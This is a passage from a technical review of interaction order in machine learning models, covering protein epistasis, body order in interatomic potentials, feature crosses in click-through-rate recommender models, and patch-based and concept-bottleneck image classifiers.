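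These gains may not measure high-order interaction. When the training data were sparser, the share credited to high orders rose above 80% on AAV2 and on another fluorescent protein, although less data should make high-order terms harder to learn. Sethi and Zhou suggest that the deeper models describe sparse data more economically. If so, part of the gain comes from how the networks fit the data. A one-layer network may also be a poor pairwise model, since it builds all its pairs from a single round of products. In the paper's public reviews, reviewers asked for comparisons with other methods that fit explicit interactions and questioned whether one sigmoid is enough.

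Claims about learned epistasis need simple baselines too. The MULTI-evolve paper claimed that its method, which combines protein language models with a neural network, can universally learn interactions from single and double mutants. A later preprint, highlighted on the preprint discussion site preLights, compared the method with additive models and found no evidence that it had learned any interactions.

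### Energy terms and the number of atoms

A machine-learned interatomic potential is trained on slow quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and from that energy the forces on them. The body order of an energy term is the number of atoms that enter it, which is the interaction order when the features are atoms. For example, a term for the angle between two bonds has body order 3.

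Most potentials assign an energy to each atom based on its neighbours within a few ångströms. A term that involves the atom and three neighbours has body order 4. Listing every triple of neighbours would be slow, so many models multiply together sums over all neighbours, which covers every triple at once. The products also include terms in which the same neighbour appears twice, so a nominally four-body feature contains some lower-order effects.

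*MACE* (2022) introduces a network that builds four-body terms in a single layer, each combining an atom with three neighbours. In the second layer, each of those neighbours brings information about three more atoms, which gives a maximum body order of 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. Earlier networks exchanged only two-body messages and needed up to five rounds of them before accuracy levelled off. Each extra round raises the body order but also gives an atom information about more distant atoms, so it was unclear which of the two had improved accuracy.

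MACE raises the body order without extending the range, and it reaches its best accuracy with fewer layers. Higher-order messages also made the error fall faster as the training set grew. A four-body version whose messages carried no directional information performed about as well as a highly accurate two-body network with directional messages. Body order therefore matters for accuracy, at least up to 4, but some of the benefit comes from geometric information that a network can get in other ways.

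### Whether potentials learn the physical terms

*The Design Space of E(3)-Equivariant Atom-Centered Interatomic Potentials* (2022) cites ample evidence that the energy of many systems is nearly a sum of low-order terms. Chong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this on clusters of eight hydrogen atoms in *Resolving the Body-Order Paradox of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. The physical definition of these terms starts from isolated atoms. The two-body term is the energy of a pair in empty space minus the energies of its two atoms, the three-body term is the energy of a triple minus all its lower-order terms, and so on.

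The terms did not shrink. They alternated in sign and grew with the order, and a near-exact quantum calculation gave the same pattern as the standard approximate one. Much of this comes from the reference point. Chong and colleagues consider a simplified case in which every cluster of two or more atoms gains the same energy ε per atom. The terms are then 2ε, −3ε, 4ε and so on. Multiplying each by the number of subsets of that size among eight atoms gives the following totals:

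| Highest body order included | Predicted binding energy of the cluster |
|---|---|
| 2 | 56ε |
| 3 | −112ε |
| 4 | 168ε |
| 5 | −112ε |
| 6 | 56ε |
| 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 8ε (correct) |

Truncating the series at any order gives nonsensical energies, even though the true energy is just ε per atom. Measuring from an effective atom with energy ε already included would make the function additive. The isolated atom plays the same part as the wild type in protein studies. But the reference point can't explain everything, because forces do not depend on it and the high-order force terms of the real clusters did not shrink either.

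Chong and colleagues then trained three networks on whole clusters: MACE, an older design called SOAP-BPNN, and PET, a transformer with no limit on body order. All three predicted the energy of new clusters to within 0.025 eV per atom. On the smaller fragments that define the physical terms, their average error was about 0.325 eV per atom, 13 times as large. None of the networks had learned the physical terms. MACE's decomposition was nearly complete at body order 4, while PET's terms oscillated without settling.

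A potential with limited body order can be accurate even when the physical many-body series doesn't converge. The network only has to match energies for arrangements like those in its training data, which doesn't include isolated fragments in empty space. A low-order sum can fit these realistic arrangements well, just as a pairwise model can fit a table whose true function has three-way interactions.

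The networks could learn the physical terms when the training set included fragments. Adding 1% of the 98,400 available fragments was enough for MACE and PET to reproduce the terms up to about order 6. Adding all of them made MACE's error on whole clusters 3.4 times as large but lowered PET's. PET also had the lowest error on clusters of intermediate density, which none of the networks had seen in training. Chong and colleagues conclude that designing potentials around a series whose terms shrink quickly has little value, although they tested only small clusters of one element.

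Newer designs remove the cap on interaction order. *Overcoming the limitations of body-ordered potentials for atomistic machine learning* (Bigi, Domina and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that multiplies features together six times in each layer. Each multiplication doubles the order, so a layer reaches interactions among 64 neighbours, more than an atom usually has. The researchers, three of whom also worked on the hydrogen study, still cite evidence that body-ordered models generalise better to unfamiliar structures, and they caution that being able to express every order does not automatically make predictions more accurate.

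## Recommender systems with explicit feature crosses

Online platforms have far more data than protein laboratories, often billions of logged examples of a single task, but most combinations of input values never appear in that data. The task is usually click-through-rate (CTR) prediction, estimating the probability that a user will click on an item such as an advertisement, a video or an app. The input columns describe the user (age, city), the item (brand, seller) and the context (hour, position on the page). Most columns hold categories, and a model typically turns each category into an indicator that is 1 when the category applies and 0 otherwise.

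A feature cross is the product of two indicators, so it is 1 only when both categories apply. The TensorFlow tutorial *Deep & Cross Network (DCN)* gives the example of a customer who has bought both bananas and cooking books and is therefore more likely to click on a blender. Without crosses, a model can only add an effect for bananas to an effect for cooking books. Squaring an indicator doesn't change it, so polynomial degree and interaction order are the same on such data, and a model with one weight per indicator is a GAM.

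Giving every cross its own weight is infeasible. Criteo, a public dataset of advertising clicks, has 46 million rows, 39 columns and 5.55 million distinct indicator features (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *BarsCTR*). That makes up to 15 trillion possible pairwise crosses. Each row contains 741 crosses, so even if none repeated, the dataset would contain 0.2% of the possible crosses.

### Factorization machines

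Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, replaced the separate weights with dot products. Each feature i has a weight wᵢ and a short vector vᵢ of k numbers, now usually called an embedding. The prediction is

ŷ = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different features. Because each vector appears in many pairs, data on one cross help to estimate others. In Rendle's example, Alice has rated *Star Wars* 1 out of 5 and has never rated *Star Trek*. A separate weight for the cross of Alice and *Star Trek* would stay at zero. But Bob likes both films, which pulls their vectors together, so the factorization machine predicts that Alice will react to *Star Trek* much as she did to *Star Wars*.

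The sum over pairs looks expensive, but an identity removes the need to list them. Take one position in the vectors, and let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the entries of three features at that position, each multiplied by its xᵢ. Then

(a₁ + a₂ + a₃)² = a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + 2(a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₂a₃)

so the sum of the three products is half the difference between the squared sum and the sum of squares. Adding the results for all k positions gives the full pairwise term. Suppose x = (1, 1, 2), v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (2, 1) and v₃ = (−1, 3).

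| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| v₁x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| v₂x₂ | 2 | 1 |
| v₃x₃ | −2 | 6 |
| Square of the sum | 1 | 49 |
| Sum of the squares | 9 | 37 |
| Half the difference | −4 | 6 |

The total is 2. Going pair by pair gives the same answer. The dot products are 2, −1 and 1, and the products of the features are 1, 2 and 2, so the sum is 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. The identity saves no work with three features, but on a Criteo row it replaces 741 dot products with one pass over 39 vectors.

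A factorization machine therefore cannot model interactions above order 2, and a small k further limits the pairwise weights it can express. With a large enough k it could express any set of pairwise weights, but Rendle recommends a small k for sparse data because there is too little data to estimate a more complex model.

### Higher orders

The same paper defines factorization machines of any order. To get the weight of a three-way product, the model multiplies three vectors entry by entry and sums the results. *Higher-Order Factorization Machines* (2016) supplies a training algorithm for these versions, which it notes the original lacked. Its formula multiplies only distinct features, whereas the ordinary polynomial kernel also includes products with repeats such as x₁²x₂ (*Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines*, 2016). According to the *Factorization Machines* chapter of the textbook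 Dive into Deep Learning, numerical instability can spoil the gains from higher orders.

Cross networks raise the order by stacking layers. *Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions* (2017) introduced them, and Google researchers later published a more expressive version, DCN V2. The input x₀ is a long vector that joins the embeddings of all the features in a row. Each layer computes

x₍ₗ₊₁₎ = x₀ * (W xₗ + b) + xₗ

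where * multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and training sets the matrix W and the vector b separately for each layer. (The bilinear layers in some transformers are close relatives.) If xₗ has degree l + 1, then W xₗ + b has at most that degree, and multiplying by x₀ adds one. Since x₀ has degree 1, l layers reach degree l + 1.

For example, let x₀ = (a, b, c), let the added vector be zero, and let W move each entry up one place, with the first going to the end. The first layer gives (a + ab, b + bc, c + ca). The first entry after the second layer is a(b + bc) + a + ab = a + 2ab + abc, which has order 3. The order can be lower than the degree, because multiplying entries of x₀ from the same feature's embedding raises the degree without adding a new feature.

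Most cross networks run in parallel with an ordinary deep network, and the model combines their outputs. Only the cross network limits interaction order, so the full model can use interactions of any order. Removing a cross layer changes how easily the model learns certain feature products, but not which interaction orders it can express.

Other designs learn the interaction order during training. The Adaptive Factorization Network (AFN) of 2020 multiplies features by exponentiating a weighted sum of their logarithms, since exp(w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …) = x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · …. A feature whose weight is zero drops out, so the learned weights determine how many features each product contains. The logarithms require positive inputs. More recent work includes EulerNet (2023) and *Deep Cross-Division Network for Product-and-Ratio Feature Interactions in Industrial Ranking* (2026), which uses ratios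 as well as products. The ratio x₁/x₂ has order 2 because it involves two features, although no polynomial of finite degree equals it.

### Twenty-four models, retuned

Zhu and colleagues ran more than 7,000 experiments on 24 CTR models, an average of 73 for each model and setting, with identical data splits. The table shows test AUC for the smaller embedding setting on Criteo and on Avazu, a 40-million-row dataset from another advertising company.

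| Model | Order cap | Parameters (Criteo) | Criteo | Avazu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 0.9 million | 0.7934 | 0.7775 |
| Factorization machine (FM) | 2 | 15.5 million | 0.8086 | 0.7887 |
| Field-weighted FM | 2 | 15.5 million | 0.8112 | 0.7907 |
| Field-aware FM | 2 | 139.3 million | 0.8113 | 0.7931 |
| Higher-order FM | 3 | 30.1 million | 0.8107 | 0.7891 |
| Plain deep network | none | 19.2 million | 0.8140 | 0.7928 |
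| Deep & Cross Network | none | 19.2 million | 0.8144 | 0.7931 |
| AFN with a deep network | none | 56.0 million | 0.8138 | 0.7929 |
| ONN | none | 287.2 million | 0.8148 | 0.7992 |

The cap of 3 for the higher-order FM is inferred from its parameter count, which fits one additional set of vectors. The field-weighted FM multiplies each dot product by a learned weight for the features' pair of columns. The field-aware FM gives each feature a different vector for every column its partner can come from. ONN passes the field-aware crosses to a deep network.

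The best pairwise model has an AUC 0.0035 lower than the best model of any kind on Criteo and 0.0061 lower on Avazu. It achieves 84% of the best overall model's improvement over logistic regression on Criteo and 72% on Avazu.

Interaction order explains only part of the remaining gap. The higher-order FM adds triples to the FM, which doubles the parameters and gains 0.0021 on Criteo and 0.0004 on Avazu. The field-weighted FM gains 0.0026 and 0.0020 over the FM with almost no change in order or size. With larger embeddings, the higher-order FM overtakes the field-weighted FM on Criteo (0.8115 against 0.8098) but not on Avazu. In that setting, a pass over the Criteo data took 102 minutes with the higher-order FM and 18 minutes with the FM.

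On Avazu, the plain deep network does no better than the field-aware FM, even though the network has no cap on interaction order. ONN beats the plain network there by 0.0064. ONN receives pairwise crosses, which the plain network can already express, so the improvement must come from making these interactions easier to learn or from ONN's greater size.

The differences among deep models looked larger in the original papers. The next table gives the AUC of four of these models, both from the literature and after retuning in the setting with larger embeddings.

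| Model | Criteo, published | Criteo, retuned | Avazu, published | Avazu, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInt+ | 0.8083 | 0.8134 | 0.7774 | 0.7953 |
| FiGNN | 0.8062 | 0.8141 | 0.7762 | 0.7944 |
| FiBiNET | 0.8103 | 0.8134 | 0.7832 | 0.8003 |
| AFN+ | 0.8074 | 0.8134 | 0.7555 | 0.7965 |

On Criteo, the AUC gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 0.0041 in the published results to 0.0007 when the models are retuned under the same setup. The published results used different data splits and ways of handling rare categories, so part of the original gap did not come from the models. Better preprocessing and tuning also improved the simple models. The retuned FM reaches 0.8086, higher than the 0.8067 published for the Deep & Cross Network. Zhu and colleagues ran the Deep & Cross Network 544 times on Criteo and still could not distinguish its accuracy from that of DeepFM, which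 joins an FM to a deep network.

The benchmark's two datasets are anonymized and lack user IDs, so it could not test the strengths of models that rely on a user's history. It also splits the data randomly, whereas a deployed model has to predict future clicks from past ones. A follow-up, *BARS* (2022), extended the comparison to 32 models and a third dataset, KKBox.

### The value of 0.001

CTR researchers treat an improvement of 0.001 in AUC or log loss as practically significant. Zhu and colleagues trace the convention to papers from Google, Microsoft and Huawei. Platforms apply their models to so many impressions that a slightly better ranking can add a lot of revenue. The convention relies on the experience of companies that don't publish the underlying revenue figures.

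An AUC difference of 0.001 is also larger than it sounds. On Criteo, ONN beats logistic regression by 0.0214, so 0.001 is about a twentieth of the gain from a decade of model design. Clicks depend heavily on chance, which shrinks the differences between models, as it did on the noisy tables in TabArena. Sampling error is not much of an obstacle to measuring these differences. With 4.6 million test rows, about a quarter of them clicks, the standard error of an AUC near 0.81 is roughly 0.00025, and it is smaller still for the difference between two models tested on the same rows.

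But tuning can easily change a model's score by more than 0.001. Retuning raised the scores of the four models in the table by 0.003 to 0.008 on Criteo. Researchers who tune their own model thoroughly but copy settings for the competing models can therefore report a gain several times the "significant" 0.001 without any real improvement.

### Products in plain networks

According to TensorFlow, ordinary networks can't efficiently approximate even second- or third-order feature crosses. A single hidden unit can compute one cross of two indicators exactly, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁x₂ when both are 0 or 1. But there are too many crosses for a network to have a unit for each, so it has to work with embeddings and approximate something like their dot product.

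A ReLU network needs many hidden units to approximate a dot product. Up to scale, the product ab is the square of a + b minus the square of a − b, and the network has to build each square out of straight pieces. If a and b lie between −1 and 1, ten equal pieces per square keep the error in ab below 0.01. A dot product of two vectors with 16 entries contains 32 squares, so it needs about 300 hidden units in place of 16 multiplications. A network of ordinary size has that many units, but it must also learn the right directions and slopes from noisy data. Rendle and three co-authors reported in 2020 that learning a dot product this way took a large network and a lot of data, and that a well-tuned dot product gave better recommendations than the learned alternative.

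The benchmark results suggest that the plain network's disadvantage depends on embedding size. On Criteo, it trailed the Deep & Cross Network by only 0.0004 with small embeddings and by 0.0029 with larger ones. The 2017 paper on cross networks reported that its model had a lower log loss than a plain network with nearly ten times as many parameters.

### Depth in deployed systems

*LiRank* (2024), which describes LinkedIn's ranking models, reports that two DCN V2 layers, which model interactions up to degree 3, captured enough interaction in offline experiments. Further layers brought diminishing gains and made training and serving much slower. Without adding more layers, LinkedIn's engineers then ran a version of the cross network with attention in parallel with the original, which gave a statistically significant improvement in feed ranking.

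Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) at Meta stack factorization machines in *Wukong* to try to gain accuracy from higher-order interactions. In each layer, one block takes the dot products between all pairs of embeddings and uses a small ordinary neural network to turn them into new embeddings. A second block recombines the old embeddings linearly, which keeps the lower-order interactions. Pairing the embeddings doubles the nominal maximum order with each layer, so it reaches 2, 4 and 8 after one, two and three layers, while cross layers reach 2, 3 and 4.

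The interaction order can more than double in one layer, however, because the doubling comes from the products alone and the small networks also apply nonlinear functions. For example, if ab and cd are crosses of indicators, a single unit that computes ReLU(ab + cd − 1) returns abcd. One Wukong layer can therefore produce an interaction of order 4, and wider sums can produce higher orders. Adding layers makes these high-order products easier to build.

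On six public datasets, Wukong had the highest AUC on four and tied with FinalMLP, which combines two ordinary networks, on the other two. It led the best competitor by 0.003 to 0.004 on three datasets and by 0.0006 on the largest, a version of Criteo with four billion rows, where Wukong scored 0.8106, MaskNet 0.8100 and DCN V2 0.8096. On the app-usage dataset Frappe, log loss was 0.176 for Wukong and 0.128 for FinalMLP, so Wukong's probabilities were less reliable even though its ranking was as good.

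Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on an internal dataset with 146 billion rows and 720 features. They held the embedding tables at 627 billion parameters and enlarged only the part of each model that combines embeddings. Log loss improved by about 0.1% each time the computation per example quadrupled, over a hundredfold range, or about a third of a percent in total. They consider a 0.02% improvement significant on this dataset. At equal computation, Wukong's log loss was about 0.2% better than the other models', and DCN V2, the best of the others, needed 40 times the computation to match it.

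### Order or size

The Meta experiments enlarged models in several ways at once, so they don't directly show what order contributes. When Zhang and colleagues doubled one setting at a time, adding layers improved Wukong substantially, which they attribute to higher-order interactions. Enlarging the small networks inside the layers also improved it considerably, though this doesn't change the nominal order. Adding layers increases the order, but it also adds parameters, computation and nonlinear steps.

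Their comparison with DCN V2 isn't a clean test either. Enlarging DCN V2's cross network gave no improvement, which would fit the view that orders beyond the first few contribute little. But training was also unstable at large sizes. The loss eventually exploded, and the team had to estimate the model's quality from the period before that, so optimization problems may explain the lack of improvement. AFN, which can choose any order, didn't improve with size either.

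Nearly all the competitors include an ordinary deep network, which has no cap on interaction order. Wukong's lead at equal computation therefore has to come from learning useful interactions with less computation or less data, rather than from expressing interactions that the others can't. Similarly, ONN's gain on Avazu came from crosses that a plain network could in principle have found. A test of order itself would need a version of Wukong with no nonlinear functions inside its layers, as in the epistatic transformer for proteins, and with the width adjusted so that every depth uses the same computation.

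Comparing loss curves across scales can also separate a better design from a bigger model, which a comparison at one size can't do. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) tested more than 40 changes to the model, the data or the optimizer, training each version at several scales and enlarging the model and the training data together. The validation loss of every version closely followed a power law, with coefficients that depended on the change. If a model limited to low-order interactions is missing high-order terms it needs, its loss curve should flatten while the unrestricted model's curve keeps falling.

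Research since Wukong has continued to focus on scale. *RankMixer* (2025) is another design for scaling up industrial ranking models. *ROCS* (2026) aims to reduce the computation large recommenders need by sharing it within a request, and cites OneTrans, which uses one transformer for both feature interactions and the sequence of a user's past actions. Designers who choose an ordinary transformer no longer have to decide how many features may interact.

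### Evidence from online tests

Companies usually make the final decision on whether to adopt a new model with an online A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to the old or the new model and compares clicks, purchases or revenue. Google's researchers reported that DCN V2 significantly improved offline accuracy and online business metrics across many of the company's ranking systems. *DCN^2* (Škrlj, Mramor and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor developed at the advertising company Teads. The new model makes over half a billion predictions per second and outperformed DCN V2 both offline and in A/B tests.

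Random assignment makes an A/B test good evidence that replacing one complete system with another improved the chosen metric. The test includes effects that offline data miss, such as slower responses from a larger model and users' reactions to items the old model would never have shown them. It is much weaker evidence about why the metric improved. Škrlj and colleagues made three changes: they reduced the information lost in the cross layers, added learned weights to deal with categories that share an embedding, and added a layer that imitates the field-aware factorization machine. That layer supplies pairwise terms the model could already express, so even testing each change separately would provide little evidence about high-order interactions.

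Outsiders can't repeat the tests because the data, the traffic and often the baseline are private. Companies also have little reason to publish failed experiments, so the published record probably overstates the typical gain. Some claims also lack figures. Zhang and colleagues state that they verified Wukong online, but report only the offline results.

It is equally hard to infer from companies' production models which interaction orders matter for accuracy. LinkedIn stopped at two cross layers partly because more would have slowed training and serving. When a model must score many items per request within a strict time limit, engineers may leave out a useful third-order or fourth-order term simply because it takes too long to compute.

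## Images: models that add up patches or concepts

A column in a click log, such as the user's city, means the same thing in every row, but what a pixel means changes from photograph to photograph because an object can appear anywhere, at any size and in any light. This is one reason a linear classifier on raw pixels does badly on CIFAR-10. A GAM could replace each pixel's weight with a curve, but it still couldn't combine a pixel with its neighbours. A model with pairwise terms would have to fit about 94 pairs of pixel values for every training image.

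Even a model that includes pairs and triples of pixels can miss a simple pattern. In one such pattern, a coin is flipped for every row and every column of a grid, and a pixel is white if its row's coin matches its column's and black otherwise. A person can easily tell this patchwork from random dots. But any three pixels show all eight colour combinations equally often in both kinds of image, so terms that use up to three pixels explain none of the variance in the label (patchwork or random dots). A model with one term for each 2 × 2 block separates the two almost perfectly, because every block in a patchwork has an even number of white pixels, while about half the blocks in random dots have an odd number.

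### Sums over patches

Image models with restricted interactions often start from patches. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that add up evidence from small patches, with no interaction between the patches. ImageNet is a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Brendel and Bethge's BagNets modify ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network. Most of its 3 × 3 filters become 1 × 1 filters, which don't mix neighbouring positions, so each unit in the last layer depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier turns the 2,048 numbers computed from each patch into evidence for each class, and the network averages this evidence over the whole image. The result is a GAM whose features are overlapping patches, which all share one shape function. They point out that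 for such a model, a picture of five unconnected wheels contains more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

The table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the right class is among the model's five best guesses.

| Model | Region in which pixels can interact | Share of the image's area | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% |
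| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% |
| VGG-16 | whole image | 100% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 100% | about 93% |

BagNet-17 matches AlexNet, and both beat the earlier models that counted hand-designed local features, which reached at most 75% top-5 accuracy. Much of the progress on ImageNet up to 2019 therefore didn't require interactions between distant parts of an image. But BagNet-33 makes roughly three quarters more top-5 errors than ResNet-50. Top-5 accuracy probably understates the loss, since a model that uses only a dog's fur may still include the right breed among its five guesses.

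BagNets limit how far apart interacting pixels can be, but a 33 × 33 patch contains 3,267 colour values, and any number of them can interact. BagNet results therefore provide little evidence about interaction order as defined for tabular data, where it means the number of features that interact.

Some of the local evidence is specific to the dataset. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for photographs. Accuracy depends more on how many patches support a class than on how strongly they do. Replacing each patch's evidence with 0 or 1, using a well-chosen threshold, lowered BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy by only 3 to 4 points.

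*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) applies the same idea to classifying chest X-rays. It reports that the most influential patches form a lung-shaped region in the middle of the image, although the model had no information about where the lungs are.

A network can add up scores for patches and still use interactions among any number of them. The vision transformer in *SAP-ViT* (2026), which treats an image as a sequence of patches, computes its prediction from scores for individual patches. But its attention layers have already mixed information between patches, so each score can depend on the whole image.

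### Products of patch features

Convolutional kernels can limit how many patches interact. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (Bietti, 2021) tests two-layer kernels on CIFAR-10. The first layer compares 3 × 3 patches of two images with an exponential kernel, which does not limit the degree of interactions within a patch. Pooling then averages the results over nearby positions. The second layer compares small neighbourhoods of these pooled patch features, and Bietti varied the degree of this layer's kernel.

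The degree of the second layer sets how many patches can interact. Suppose a and b measure how similar two images are at two patches. Degree 1 adds them, so the model is a sum of functions of single patches. Degree 2 squares the sum, and (a + b)² contains the product ab, which lets the model use functions of both patches. Degree 3 adds functions of three patches.

| Degree of the second layer | Accuracy, 3 × 3 neighbourhoods | Accuracy, 5 × 5 neighbourhoods |
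|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | – |
| 2 | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 87.7% | 88.2% |
| 4 | – | 88.3% |
| No limit (exponential) | 87.9% | 88.3% |

A model that adds up functions of single 3 × 3 patches doubles the 40% accuracy of a linear classifier on raw pixels. With the smaller neighbourhoods, removing the limit on interactions adds another 7.0 points, of which pairs of patches account for 6.0 and triples for 0.8. Bietti suggests that some images may require interactions among at least three patches. The evidence for this is about 80 of the 10,000 test images, and the remaining gain from interactions among more than three patches is smaller than the sampling error.

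The cap in these experiments is not strict, because the kernels also divide by the overall size of the features in a neighbourhood, which depends on every patch in it. When Bietti replaced the degree-2 kernel with a purely quadratic one, accuracy with 10,000 training images fell from 79.4% to 78.0%. That drop is about as large as the gap between degree 2 and no limit in the table, so a strict cap at pairs would probably reduce accuracy by more than the table shows.

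Limiting interactions inside the patches reduced accuracy more than limiting interactions between them. With a first layer of degree 2 and no limit in the second, accuracy was 85.1%, 2.8 points below the unrestricted kernel. With degree 2 in both layers, it was 82.2%. Each term of the model with degree 2 in both layers combines at most four pixel values, apart from the division by size, so it is the closest of Bietti's models to a low-order model on pixels.

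Pooling affected accuracy far more than degree did. When trained on 10,000 images, a version without pooling got less than 40% of test images right, compared with about 80% for the pooled kernels. Pooling favours functions that change little when a pattern moves, so the model doesn't have to learn the same interaction separately at every position.

All these kernels have fixed features, and even the best is almost eight points less accurate than a good trained network, which reaches 96%. Some of this difference could come from high-order interactions that a kernel cannot learn from 50,000 images. The small gap between degree 3 and no degree limit therefore shows only that this kind of kernel gains little from higher degrees.

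### Additive models on concepts

Concept bottleneck models restrict only the last step. An unrestricted network converts an image into scores for concepts that a person can name, and a simpler model, called the head, predicts the class from those scores.

Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, tested heads limited to low-order feature interactions on two sets of bird photographs. They ran each photograph through a ResNet-50 and used linear classifiers to score 278 attributes of bird parts, such as orange legs or a needle-shaped beak, at every position in the image. The highest score for each attribute became an input to the head. They also used a private dataset of household objects with 2,618 concepts, where the task was to identify the object in each marked box. They left additive models on raw pixels to future work.

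The Neural Basis Model (NBM) is a version of the neural additive model with fewer parameters. A single network outputs 100 curves, and each feature's shape function is a weighted sum of them. The pairwise version models each pair of features with a weighted sum of shared surfaces. With 278 concepts there are 38,503 pairs, and sharing the surfaces reduces the number of parameters from 320 million to 66 million on the larger bird dataset.

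The same three researchers tested SPAM, their low-rank polynomial model, on the same concepts, so the results fit in one table. CUB has 200 species with about 30 training images each, and iNaturalist Birds has 1,486 species with about 280 each. The last column is mean average precision, a standard object-detection score.

| Head | Order cap | CUB (accuracy) | iNaturalist Birds (accuracy) | Household objects (precision) |
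|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 74.5% | 39.3% | 0.192 |
| Neural additive model | 1 | 76.3% | 41.9% | 0.206 |
| NBM | 1 | 76.8% | 42.3% | 0.217 |
| NBM with pairs | 2 | 77.7% | 46.8% | 0.238 |
| SPAM, linear | 2 | 77.9% | 46.1% | 0.236 |
| SPAM, neural | 2 | 77.6% | 46.9% | – |
| SPAM, linear | 3 | 77.4% | 46.8% | 0.237 |
| SPAM, neural | 3 | 77.5% | 47.2% | – |
| Neural network | none | 76.8% | 45.8% | 0.238 |

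The best pairwise heads beat the unrestricted network by about a point on both bird datasets and match it on object images. Adding pairs to the NBM raises accuracy by 0.9 points on CUB and by 4.6 points on iNaturalist, which has over nine times as many images per species for estimating the pairs. Adding triples changes accuracy by less than a point in either direction.

Small differences in the table aren't reliable. The CUB test set has 5,794 images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about half a point. Radenovic and colleagues report results on the validation images and appear to have used the same images to choose each model's settings, which would make all the models look somewhat better than they are.

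Few of the pairs seem to matter. Dubey and colleagues trained a pairwise SPAM on CUB with a penalty that sets weak interactions to zero, and found that 6% of the possible pairs were enough for competitive accuracy. To test how well people could follow the pairwise terms, they showed participants the seven most important terms behind a prediction and asked them to guess which of two species the model had chosen. Participants were right 71% of the time for pairwise SPAM, 67% for a linear model, and 65% for an unrestricted network explained with LIME, a method that approximates a network near one input with a linear model.

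### The work of the concept network

The unrestricted head in this comparison receives the same concept scores as the capped heads, so the comparison cannot measure interactions that the ResNet-50 computed earlier from the pixels. If the scores already identify the species, a head of order 1 is enough.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated how much information the 112 concepts commonly used with this dataset contain about a bird's species. Classifiers trained on human annotations of each photograph, including some with no limit on interactions, identified the species at most 37.5% of the time. A linear model trained on a ResNet-50's concept scores reached 72%. The network's scores therefore contain a lot of information about the species that the annotations lack.

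The training labels help to explain this. Researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, but the ResNet-50 matched the shared labels 95.8% of the time. It could do so by recognising the species and predicting its typical concepts, whether or not they were visible. Its score for a red wing, for example, would then depend partly on the species.

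Saralajew and colleagues repeated the test with BagNets in place of the ResNet-50, so that each concept score came from a single small patch.

| Concept network | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, species accuracy falls to roughly the level achievable from the human annotations. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores comes from context beyond a local patch. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks differ in more than patch size. The 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit either, because a single paid worker annotated each photograph and a network can pick up shades of colour or shape that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

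The scores for body, wing and tail concepts were untrustworthy even in BagNet-33, which uses small patches, because they came mostly from patches near the head, the most useful part for identifying the species. Training on the annotations of individual photographs reduced this bias.

Radenovic and colleagues used different concepts and trained their attribute classifiers at the marked locations of the bird's parts, which may have reduced the problem. But their ResNet-50 features also depend on most of the image, so similar information about the species could have entered their scores. Their result shows that pairs of concepts are enough once a deep network has computed the concepts, but not that recognising birds from photographs needs only low-order interactions.

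### Interactions between distant parts

Brendel and Bethge also measured how much distant parts of an image interact in ordinary networks. They covered patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate changes in a class score with the change when all were covered. In an additive model, if covering the wheels lowers the bicycle score by 2 and covering the frame lowers it by 1, covering both lowers it by 3. In VGG-16, the sum and the joint change agreed closely for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions.

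The test measures agreement by correlation, which can miss some interactions. If covering all the parts together always had half the summed effect of covering each one separately, the correlation would still be perfect. But another test supports the result for VGG-16. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with an algorithm that roughly preserves local textures but destroys overall shapes. VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognise.

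Results from Bietti's kernels are consistent with long-distance interactions playing a small role on CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide. Based on the patches and pooling filters, the region in which patches can interact is about 11 pixels wide for the kernel with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, 15 for the one with 5 × 5 neighbourhoods, and 27 for a three-layer kernel. The unrestricted versions of these kernels reached 87.9%, 88.3% and 88.2% accuracy, respectively, so widening the region beyond 15 pixels brought no gain. A trained network might use longer distances better because it can learn which distant features to combine.

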